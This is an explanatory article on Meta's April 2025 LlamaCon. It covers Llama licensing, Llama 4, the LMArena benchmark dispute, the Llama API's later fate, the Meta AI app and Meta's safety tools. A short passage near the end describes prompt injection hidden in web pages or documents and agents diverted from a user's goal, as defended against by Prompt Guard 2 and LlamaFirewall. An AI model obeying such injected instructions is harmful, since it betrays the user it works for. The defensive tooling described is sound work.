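# LlamaCon, April 2025: What Meta Announced and Argued About Open-Weight Llama Models

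## What was LlamaCon, and where did Llama stand when it opened?

LlamaCon was Meta's first conference devoted entirely to Llama, its family of large language models. Llama had previously been featured only at Connect, Meta's general conference. The one-day event took place on April 29, 2025, in Menlo Park, California. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Meta let outsiders download the Llama models and run them on their own machines, and the conference was for developers who did so.

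The day began at 10:15 a.m. with a keynote of about 30 minutes, according to Engadget's live blog, *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025). Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, led it. Manohar Paluri, a vice president of AI, and Angela Fan, a research scientist, joined him to demonstrate the Llama API, a new service for using Llama on Meta's servers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then talked on stage with Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of Databricks, which makes software for building machine-learning applications. Developer sessions filled the afternoon. Meta's *Explore all the LlamaCon action on-demand* lists talks on the newest models, customising them and security tools. Zuckerberg returned for a closing conversation, scheduled for 4 p.m., with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella was an unusual guest because Microsoft was a major backer of OpenAI, one of Meta's main competitors.

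LlamaCon was a small event by Meta's standards. In *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, a report for the German publisher heise, Winkler put the online audience at 30,000 for the keynote and below 10,000 soon afterwards. Meta streamed only the keynote and the two conversations, so remote viewers then had a five-hour gap.

### Open weights and closed models

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions are good. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, usually under a licence and without the training data or the full code. A closed model stays on its owner's servers. Outsiders reach it through the owner's products or through an API, an interface that lets a developer's program send requests to the model and receive its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally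 keep their most advanced models closed, as Fortune (2026) explains, and earn money by selling access.

Developers who download the weights have to find hardware to run the model, but they can train it further on private data, and Meta doesn't see the questions or answers. A Spotify engineer told the LlamaCon audience that a customised Llama kept the company's costs and response times down in features such as its AI playlists. Using an API instead avoids buying hardware, but the model's owner sets the price and can change or retire the model.

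### From a leak to an industry standard

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, with no commercial licence. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, connects this caution with Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta had put online in November 2022 and shut down after three days of criticism, partly because it cited papers that did not exist. Within weeks of Llama's release, the full model had leaked, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop it spreading. Two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to warn about fraud and malware, while developers and companies wrote to ask for more access.

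Inside Meta, the leak set off months of argument about the next version. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran the research lab, argued that an open model would improve faster and at lower cost. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if someone used it for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to release the model openly, and Llama 2 came out on July 18, 2023, free for research and most commercial use.

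Llama 3 followed in April 2024. By then, Google and Mistral, a Paris firm that former Meta researchers helped found, had also released well-received open models, according to Fortune (2024). In July Meta added Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta called that version the first open model at the frontier, and Goldman reports that it matched or beat the best closed models of the day on several benchmarks. Llama 3.2 added image understanding and small models for phones. Llama 3.3, a text model with 70 billion parameters, came out in December and performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model at a fraction of the running cost, according to Meta's *The future of AI* (2024). Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, told Goldman that more than 90 percent of the open models then in use derived from Llama.

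Zuckerberg set out his reasons for giving the models away in a public letter of July 2024, which IT-Online reprinted. Apple and Google set the rules on the phones through which Meta reaches its users, and he did not want Meta to depend in the same way on a competitor's closed AI. He argued that an open Llama would attract tools and improvements from everyone who used it, whereas a Llama that only Meta used would fare no better than the closed versions of Unix, which the free Linux operating system largely displaced. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage. Selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", he wrote, so open release did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would that of closed providers.

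This argument rests on Meta's interests, so it holds only while those interests stay the same. If Meta began selling access to its models, the point about revenue would weaken. Zuckerberg also said that Llama could become the standard only by being competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation". In 2024, Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was hard to justify in purely economic terms. Patrick Wendell, a cofounder of Databricks, saw the policy as defensive, reasoning that if the core technology is free, no one or two companies can control access to AI.

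### Why critics reject the label "open source"

Zuckerberg and Meta regularly call Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has objected since Llama 2. Its definition rules out licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The organisation wrote in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It made the same objection to the Llama 3 licences in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

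Another complaint is that Meta releases too little besides the weights. Someone who has only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Meta did not disclose the datasets behind Llama 2. The European Open Source AI Index (2025), an academic project that grades models for openness, found an adequate model card for Llama 4 but no peer-reviewed paper and no datasheet describing the training data.

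Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, answered that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the strict definition, and that nobody owns the words "open source". Llama's licence does not meet the definition, though he may be right that it excludes nearly every useful model. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that it comes under "a bespoke commercial license". "Open-weight" is the accurate term, and Meta used it alongside "open source" when it launched Llama 4.

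The terms in force at LlamaCon were those of Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). Most developers could use, modify and redistribute the models without paying. The limits were these:

- A company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. The count was for the calendar month before the model's release, so a start-up that outgrew the limit later kept its rights to that version. The clause goes back to Llama 2, as Fortune (2023) reported at the time, and Goldman describes it as a deterrent aimed mainly at Meta's largest competitors.
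- Anyone distributing a product that contained Llama had to display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who used Llama's output to train another model, and then distributed that model, had to begin its name with "Llama". Before Llama 3.1, Meta had not allowed such training at all.
- Meta's use policy ruled out certain activities altogether. An electricity company, to take Meta's own example, may not use Llama to manage the grid.
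- A licensee that sued Meta on the ground that Llama infringed its intellectual property lost the licence on the day it filed.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also restricted developers in the European Union. It gave people living in the EU, and companies with their principal place of business there, no rights to the multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Meta had introduced this rule with Llama 3.2, when text-only versions remained available to Europeans. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the rule now covered the whole generation. It did not apply to ordinary users, and a company based outside the EU could still sell a Llama 4 product to European customers and have staff in its EU offices work on it. The Open Source Initiative's statement that the licence excludes "any persons in the European Union" is therefore too broad. According to The Decoder, a technology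 news site, Meta attributed the rule to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

### Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4 on Saturday, April 5, 2025, three and a half weeks before the conference. Developers could download two models, Scout and Maverick. Meta only previewed the much larger Behemoth, which was still in training and served as a teacher model for the smaller ones. The figures below are from Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

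| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | not given |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | not given |

The gap between active and total parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts, which Meta was using for the first time. A conventional "dense" model puts every token (a word or piece of a word) through all of its parameters. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Maverick's expert layers send every token through one shared block and one of 128 others. The model therefore uses about 4 percent of its parameters on each token, which makes answers cheaper and faster to produce.

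All 400 billion of Maverick's parameters still have to be loaded into memory, so it needs a server with several Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips. Scout fits on a single H100 if each parameter is compressed to four bits. Many developers had come to Llama for models small enough to run on a laptop or phone, and Llama 4 did not yet include any.

Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Llama 3 had a context length of 128,000 tokens, and Scout's 10 million was the most striking number in the launch. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, lists one million for Maverick. Meta trained Scout on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to handle inputs about forty times longer. As evidence, Meta offered tests of finding a planted piece of text in a long input and of predicting code over 10 million tokens. Neither test establishes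 that Scout can reason about everything in a document of that size.

Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. It also cited a high score for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Within days, developers were disputing whether that score reflected the model they could download.

### The competition by late April

In its launch post, Meta compared Maverick with DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on reasoning and coding. Meta claimed that Maverick achieved comparable results with less than half the active parameters. A year earlier, it had compared Llama mainly with closed American models.

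DeepSeek had changed the field in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps at length before it answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, explained how to make one. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable step-by-step thinking, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. DeepSeek then trained it on selected examples and used more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless. Other laboratories could now build on both the weights and the method.

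The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen3 on the eve of LlamaCon. The release included eight open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't cap the number of users or exclude Europeans. Users could switch each model between a "thinking" mode for hard problems and a quick mode for easy ones. Qwen3 therefore had the small models and the reasoning that Llama 4 lacked.

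Llama still had a long lead in downloads. Meta counted 650 million downloads of Llama and its derivatives in December 2024, and announced the billionth the following March in *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025). Zuckerberg put the figure at 1.2 billion on stage at LlamaCon, according to *Agents, Access, and Advantage* (2025), an attendee's account for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. That is roughly four million downloads a day since December, only slightly above the previous autumn's pace. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one developer can download the same model many times. Alibaba (2025) claimed just 300 million downloads for Qwen, but more than 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Meta's last count of Llama derivatives there, from four months earlier, was 85,000.

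Many developers wanted Meta to release a reasoning model of its own, and Meta had encouraged them to expect one. In December it had promised advances in reasoning with Llama 4. In January, in remarks that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Zuckerberg told investors that the reasoning models were "looking good" and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". Meta had released no reasoning model by April 29 and announced none that day. When the subject came up on stage, Ghodsi told Zuckerberg, "We'd love to see it. Nudge, nudge."

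## Did Meta's Llama 4 benchmark results mislead developers?

Meta's results on one prominent test, LMArena, did mislead developers. The score Meta advertised came from a version of Maverick that nobody could download, and the released version ranked about thirty places lower. A more serious accusation, that Meta had trained its models on test questions, remains unproven.

### How LMArena turns votes into scores

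LMArena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors ask new, open-ended questions every day, so a model cannot do well just by memorising a fixed exam.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method common in sports rankings, to find the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. It gives each model a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If a rating R stands for a strength of 10^(R/400), the result is the formula that chess players know from Elo ratings:

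P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so, ignoring ties, A should win about 64 percent of the votes. A 17-point lead corresponds to only 52 percent.

People vote for the answer they like, and they may like it for its tone or layout without checking whether it is right. Votes can also have simpler biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one batch collected in 2026 favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and the company added a correction to its calculations in May.

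### The model behind the score

Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 Herd*, credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with a score of 1417, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta repeated the qualification in small print under a chart. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, Meta did not explain that this version differed from the one it was inviting developers to download.

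Developers soon noticed that the experimental Maverick on LMArena wrote differently from the one they were running. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, compared their answers and wrote that "they aren't close" in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. On April 8, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, with the questions, both answers and the votes. The experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

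LMArena said in an accompanying statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by April 12.

A drop of thirty places can reflect a fairly small difference in votes, because many models have similar scores. If the two versions were 100 points apart, voters would prefer the experimental one 64 percent of the time, and at 150 points, 70 percent. The Decoder also noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a widely used Anthropic model, ranked below the older Qwen 2.5. So although the released Maverick's rank was good evidence that the advertised score did not apply to it, it was weak evidence that the model was bad.

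The experimental version of Maverick did well partly because of the style of its answers. LMArena has a setting called style control, which estimates how much a model gains from features such as length and formatting and adjusts for them. With it on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. That is still far above the released version's rank of 32nd, so the tuning probably also changed things that style control does not capture.

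The tuning also hurt Meta. In *Llama 4* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that the chatty version was the easiest for people to try and that its "juvenile" character was damaging the whole release. He found the downloadable Maverick "quite smart", with a reasonable tone, but he called the LMArena results fake and said that withholding the model behind Meta's main marketing claim was a slight to the company's own developer community.

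### What Meta and its executives said

When The Verge asked about the entry, Meta replied that it experimented with all sorts of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. In Meta's defence, LMArena did not expressly forbid customised entries at the time, and the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental marked the entry as unusual. But developers choosing a model need to know how the available version performs, and they could not learn that from the name or the small print.

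In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from around the time of LlamaCon, host Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg that Maverick was in 35th place. Zuckerberg answered that many benchmarks are "quite easily gameable" and that LMArena's questions are often unlike what ordinary people ask. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", while the released model had "no tuning for that at all".

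Zuckerberg had a point about the benchmark, and the low rank of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he cited, supports it. But his answer also confirms the substance of the complaint. Meta knew that tuning a model for LMArena could lift it to the top without making it more useful, and still put the tuned model's score in the opening summary of its launch post. Zuckerberg said Meta preferred to measure the value people got from its Meta AI assistant. When Patel objected that this could not be compared across companies, Zuckerberg said only that Meta might be able to run other models and find out.

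In January 2026, as he was leaving Meta to start his own company, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä paraphrases him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun said that Zuckerberg "was really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, so his statement deserves attention, but it is probably not a first-hand account. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he described himself as having almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. If the paraphrase is accurate, the substitution extended beyond LMArena, but LeCun did not name any other benchmark in the interview.

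### Did Meta train on the test questions?

A different accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website, whose writer claimed to work on Llama 4 and to be resigning over it. According to Neowin's translation, the writer said that the model still lagged behind the best open models after repeated training, and that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training. This would be worse than entering a customised model, because it would make every published result suspect. A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

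Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to the companies hosting Llama 4, which needed several days to get their set-ups working properly. No evidence has emerged to support the post, which also claimed that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Meta's head of AI research had announced her departure days before the launch, but Lambert thought this was probably unrelated to Llama 4.

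Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored the released Maverick at 49 on an index of seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek V3 at 53. Maverick rose to 50 and Scout from 36 to 43 after the firm began accepting answers worded as "The best answer is A", which its software had been marking wrong. These scores show that Meta did not invent its models' competence on standard tests, but they can't settle the accusation that it trained the models on the test questions, because a model trained that way would do well no matter who ran the tests.

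The models did much worse on long documents. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow changes in a plot and keep track of what each character knows. With stories of 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 percent, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent. For developers analysing long texts, Meta's claim that Scout could handle 10 million tokens was potentially more misleading than the LMArena score.

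### How many versions did Meta try?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), released in the last week of April, looked beyond the Maverick entry to two million LMArena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unnamed variants on the site before a launch and published the score of only one. To identify who had made the variants, the researchers collected random battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in March, and 10 to Google. Another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

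The count is approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The period also happened to cover Meta's preparations for Llama 4. Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on LMArena. But LMArena did not deny the testing. "We helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", it said in a reply that 404 Media quotes in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

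Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it includes some random error. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several is probably too high, and the excess tends to grow with the number of entries. For 27 equally good entries with normally distributed error, the highest score should be about two standard deviations above the true rating.

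Singh and colleagues tested this on the site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error for the identical copies were roughly 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high, enough to move it up a few places on a crowded leaderboard.

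LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that picks its highest score still benefits from that noise. LMArena's other objections were stronger. The researchers' summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, whereas their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena said the assumed spread between variants, which determines the size of the gain, was arbitrary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in after the launch.

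Luck alone therefore gives a small and temporary advantage. It cannot plausibly explain the gap between second and 32nd place, which came mostly from tuning. New votes would not have corrected the Llama 4 score, because voters were still judging the experimental model. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows whether Meta submitted its highest-scoring model.

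LMArena argued that helping companies find the variant people like best is "a positive thing". It also said any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories, and said they had learned of the practice only when they questioned the organisers in November 2024. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the cherry-picking. He argued that letting companies drop their weaker scores unseen encourages them to game the site and deprives the public of useful information about how reliably each company builds good models.

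Testing also gives companies data, because they receive the questions that visitors ask their models. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy trained without LMArena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons with a small Llama 3.1 model, while the copy trained on 70 percent LMArena data won 49.9 percent. The LMArena data did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. LMArena objected that the experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that companies can train a model for LMArena's kind of question, but not whether Meta did so.

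### What LMArena changed

After the Maverick dispute, LMArena promised to update its policies. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it added that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, cover what Meta did. A company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

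Arena did not adopt their two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant tested and to limit each provider to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Companies may still test multiple unnamed variants, subject only to the system's constraints, under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena privately gives them the results and data from the conversations, and they can withdraw a variant before its rating settles.

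## What did Chris Cox and his colleagues announce, and what became of it?

At LlamaCon, Meta announced a hosted service for developers, an app for consumers and a set of security tools, but no new flagship model. As of late 2026, the hosted service still exists under another name, apparently without its most distinctive feature. Meta appears never to have released the two unfinished Llama 4 models that its executives discussed that day.

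### The keynote

Cox opened with the doubts Meta had faced two years earlier, which The Next Platform's *With Its Llama API Service, Meta Platforms Finally Becomes A Cloud* (2025) quotes at length. Colleagues had asked whether it made sense to spend so much on training a model and then give it away, and whether supporting developers would distract Meta from its own products. Outsiders expected criminals to misuse open models and doubted that open models could keep up with closed ones.

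Cox answered that Meta's engineers had built the company on open-source software and had contributed code back to those projects. He said governments and the major laboratories now agreed that open source was "here to stay". He argued that open AI could be safer, as Linux is, because people can audit and improve it "in broad daylight". The comparison is only partly right, since nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way programmers can read Linux's source code line by line.

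Cox then presented the Llama 4 models that Meta had launched three weeks earlier. He said Scout's context window was long enough to hold the entire US tax code. Price was another selling point. In figures The Next Platform took from Artificial Analysis, Scout and Maverick scored slightly higher than GPT-4o and cost 21 to 31 times less per million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both, and its price was closer to theirs than GPT-4o's was.

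Cox also pointed to the tens of thousands of models that developers had derived from Llama. One example was Nvidia's Llama-3.1 Nemotron Ultra, which outperformed DeepSeek's R1 at half the size, according to the attendee who wrote for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). It was a good advertisement for open weights, since another company had used an older Llama to compete with a reasoning model that Meta had not yet matched. Cox promised that later "dot" releases of Llama 4 would add more functions but gave no dates, according to Engadget.

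### Building with the Llama API

Until LlamaCon, developers who wanted to use Llama had to run it themselves or rent it from another company. The Llama API let them send requests to Meta's servers. According to Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025), developers could click once to create a key, which identifies the account making each request, and could try Scout and Maverick on a web page. Code written for OpenAI's API needed little change because Meta's service accepted requests in the same format. Developers replaced the web address, the key and the model's name.

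The API could also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. A small model that has learned one job well can replace a larger and more expensive one. Meta's *Fine-tuning and evaluation (Preview)* sets out the steps:

1. The developer prepares a file of sample requests and good answers. Ten examples are enough to start, but Meta recommends several hundred and says that quality matters more than quantity. Its own sample file is for tax preparation.
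2. The developer uploads the file and can have the system set part of it aside for testing. A model may do well on examples it has already seen, so the test needs fresh ones.
3. Meta's servers train Llama 3.3 8B, the only model available for tuning. The developer can set how many times training runs through the data and how strongly each batch changes the model.
4. Automatic graders score the tuned model's answers, for instance by checking for particular wording or for closeness in meaning.
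5. The developer either calls the tuned model through the API or downloads its weights and runs them elsewhere.

LlamaCon did technically include a new model, Llama 3.3 8B, though it was small and Meta presented it as a starting point for tuning. The Llama 3.3 that Meta had released in December had 70 billion parameters.

Winkler was unimpressed by the compatibility with OpenAI's format, which free tools such as llama.cpp and vLLM already offered for Llama and many other models. He found the option to train on Meta's servers and take the weights elsewhere "extremely practical" and much more open than OpenAI's service. But other companies already sold similar services that were not limited to Llama.

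Access was restricted at first. The API was free but had a waiting list, and Meta's *Build the future of AI* limits the preview to developers based in the United States. Only selected customers could use the tuning tools. Developers could also request experimental access to Llama 4 on hardware from Cerebras and Groq, which design chips for running models quickly. In *Llama API Data Commitments*, Meta promised not to train its models on developers' prompts or the answers they received, and not to use either for advertising.

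### Why Zuckerberg did not want a large API business

The Next Platform expected the API to turn Meta into a cloud company with a new source of revenue, while advertising still brought in more than 97 percent of its income. The day before the conference, Zuckerberg had described a much smaller plan in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. He wanted a "reference implementation", a plain version of the service that developers could trust to run the model as Meta intended.

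Developers had reason to want one, because companies that host open models often compress them to save money, and customers can't easily tell how much this reduces quality. Zuckerberg said people had been asking since Llama 3 for a host that ran the 405-billion-parameter model uncompressed. Like Al-Dahle, he blamed outside hosts for the poor results many people got when they first tested Llama 4.

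Zuckerberg said Meta would charge roughly what the service cost to run. He did not see it as a large business, because Meta had always earned more by using an additional GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, for advertising or content recommendations than it could by renting it out. An API would therefore be "pretty low on the list" when teams competed for chips, though Meta had enough to spare a few. When the interviewer asked what would happen if a customer's use grew very large, Zuckerberg said Meta had not thought that through.

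Developers could reasonably have taken this candid account of the economics as a warning, because a company that earns more from other uses of its chips has little reason to protect a service it sells at cost. Developers' best safeguard against a change of plan was the right to take their own weights elsewhere.

### From the Llama API to the Meta Model API

The Llama API's terms hardly changed for more than a year. On July 7, 2026, they still carried the release date of April 29, 2025, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' legal terms. Two days later, Meta launched the Meta Model API in public preview, together with a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta launches flagship Muse Spark 1.1 model with multi-agent upgrades*. The launch also renamed the Llama API, according to Meta's own terms. The document at the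 old Llama API address became the "Meta Model API Terms of Service" and now covers "Meta Models" in general instead of Llama.

| | Llama API, April 2025 | Meta Model API, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Muse Spark |
| Price | Free, limited preview | Discounted and standard tiers |
| Training on developers' content | No | Allowed in the discounted tier only |
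| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 8B, selected customers | Apparently dropped |
| Downloading tuned weights | Yes | Apparently dropped |
| Request formats | Meta's own and OpenAI's | OpenAI's and Anthropic's |

Indirect but consistent evidence suggests that Meta dropped fine-tuning. ConductAtlas' *Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) found that Meta had removed the section on fine-tuning in July, and the new service's documentation does not list it as a feature. Without fine-tuning, developers would have no custom weights to take away, although Meta had told them at LlamaCon that the models they built were "yours to take with you wherever you want to host them". The August terms provide for some downloads, including a tool for AI-assisted coding, but they forbid developers to modify or redistribute these and let Meta revoke the licence.

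Meta's promise not to train on developers' content still applies to the standard tier, but not to the discounted one. In the August wording that ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta may train its models on whatever passes through the discounted tier. It first takes steps to separate the material from the developer's account, but warns that a model could still produce something "similar or identical" for somebody else. Developers must not send confidential information through that tier and cannot exclude individual requests from training. Developers testing an idea in 2025 got both free use and privacy, but in 2026 they usually have to choose between privacy and a lower price.

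Other changes favoured developers. Meta dropped two restrictions that the API's terms had shared with the Llama licence: the rule against companies with more than 700 million monthly users and the ban on multimodal use in the EU. In October it added terms for using its models through other companies' platforms. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* notes that Meta does not receive customers' content on those platforms.

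On October 15, 2026, Meta released a newer open-weight model, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the one the Llama API could tune, so it doesn't suit developers who wanted a small, cheap model for one job.

### The Meta AI app

Meta released its first dedicated app for its AI assistant on the morning of the conference by renaming Meta View, the app that owners of its Ray-Ban smart glasses already used. The assistant ran on Llama 4 and could answer by text or voice and generate images. Users could start a conversation on the glasses and continue it on a computer. Voice was available in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant app and Llama API platform*.

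Meta's main advantage over ChatGPT was the data it already had on its users. In the United States and Canada, the assistant could draw on people's profiles and the posts they had liked. It had more information to use when people linked their Facebook and Instagram accounts.

The app also had a Discover feed, where people could publish their exchanges with the assistant. Cox said in the keynote that many people did not know what to do with Meta AI and that the feed would give them ideas. Engadget's reporter thought this exposed a larger problem, that many of Meta's users were not used to treating one of its apps as an assistant.

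By June 2025, people were posting medical questions, legal problems and other personal matters to the feed, in some cases under recognisable names and apparently without realising that strangers could read them. Meta said, correctly, that conversations stayed private unless users chose to share them. But most people think of a chatbot as private and a feed as public, and the app put a button for moving between them inside the conversation. Meta later added a clearer warning. In September 2025 it introduced Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, which moved the app's social side away from people's conversations.

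By July 2026 the assistant was running on Muse Spark 1.1. The assistant may have been renamed since then. On Meta's research site, the September page for *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) had a link labeled "Try Meta AI", while the October page for the open-weight model had one labeled "Try Muse".

### The protection tools

At LlamaCon, Meta released several free filters for what goes into and comes out of a model. Developers who run Llama themselves have to supply their own filters, whereas a company that runs a closed model can do the filtering itself.

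- **Llama Guard 4** is a model that reads a user's request or another model's answer, including any images, and classifies it as safe or as belonging to a category of harm such as violent crime.
- **Prompt Guard 2** is a much smaller model that looks for attempts to override a system's instructions. A user may type these directly, or an attacker may hide them in a web page or document that the system is going to read.
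- **LlamaFirewall** combines several checks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. It runs Prompt Guard 2 on incoming text, examines the agent's reasoning for signs that somebody has diverted it from the user's goal, and scans the code it writes for security flaws.
- **CyberSecEval 4** is a set of tests and does not filter anything. It measures how well AI systems do defensive security work, such as analysing malware and repairing vulnerable software.

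Meta also started the Llama Defenders Program, which gave selected partners AI tools for assessing their own security. These releases help developers who want to run Llama responsibly, but they do little about the misuse that Cox's early critics had feared, because anyone with the weights can leave the filters out. The tools have lasted better than most of the day's announcements. In autumn 2026, Meta's *Your next build starts with Muse* still linked to both Llama Protections and the Defenders Program.

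### The models that did not come

Many developers had hoped for a new model, and some livestream viewers were still asking about one while Zuckerberg was on stage. Winkler recommended Qwen3 to readers who wanted a reasoning model and concluded that Meta, once the leader in open language models, had become "just one of the many followers".

Businesses that used Llama were more positive. Ghodsi said it helped Databricks keep its customers' prices down and made some corporate uses possible for the first time, and Spotify's engineer also praised its cost and speed. The Next Platform called Llama the model of choice for companies that wanted more control. Meta had chosen the speakers, so their approval is weak evidence of general opinion. But a company that has tuned a model for one task doesn't need the highest benchmark score, whereas a developer choosing a model for a new project has good reason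 to compare Llama with Qwen.

Both groups wanted a smaller Llama 4. Zuckerberg told Ghodsi that the small Llama models had been the most popular with developers and that Meta was working on another, known internally as "Little Llama". Dom Divakaruni, a director of product, said at a session that afternoon that a successor to the lightweight Llama 3 model was coming "soon".

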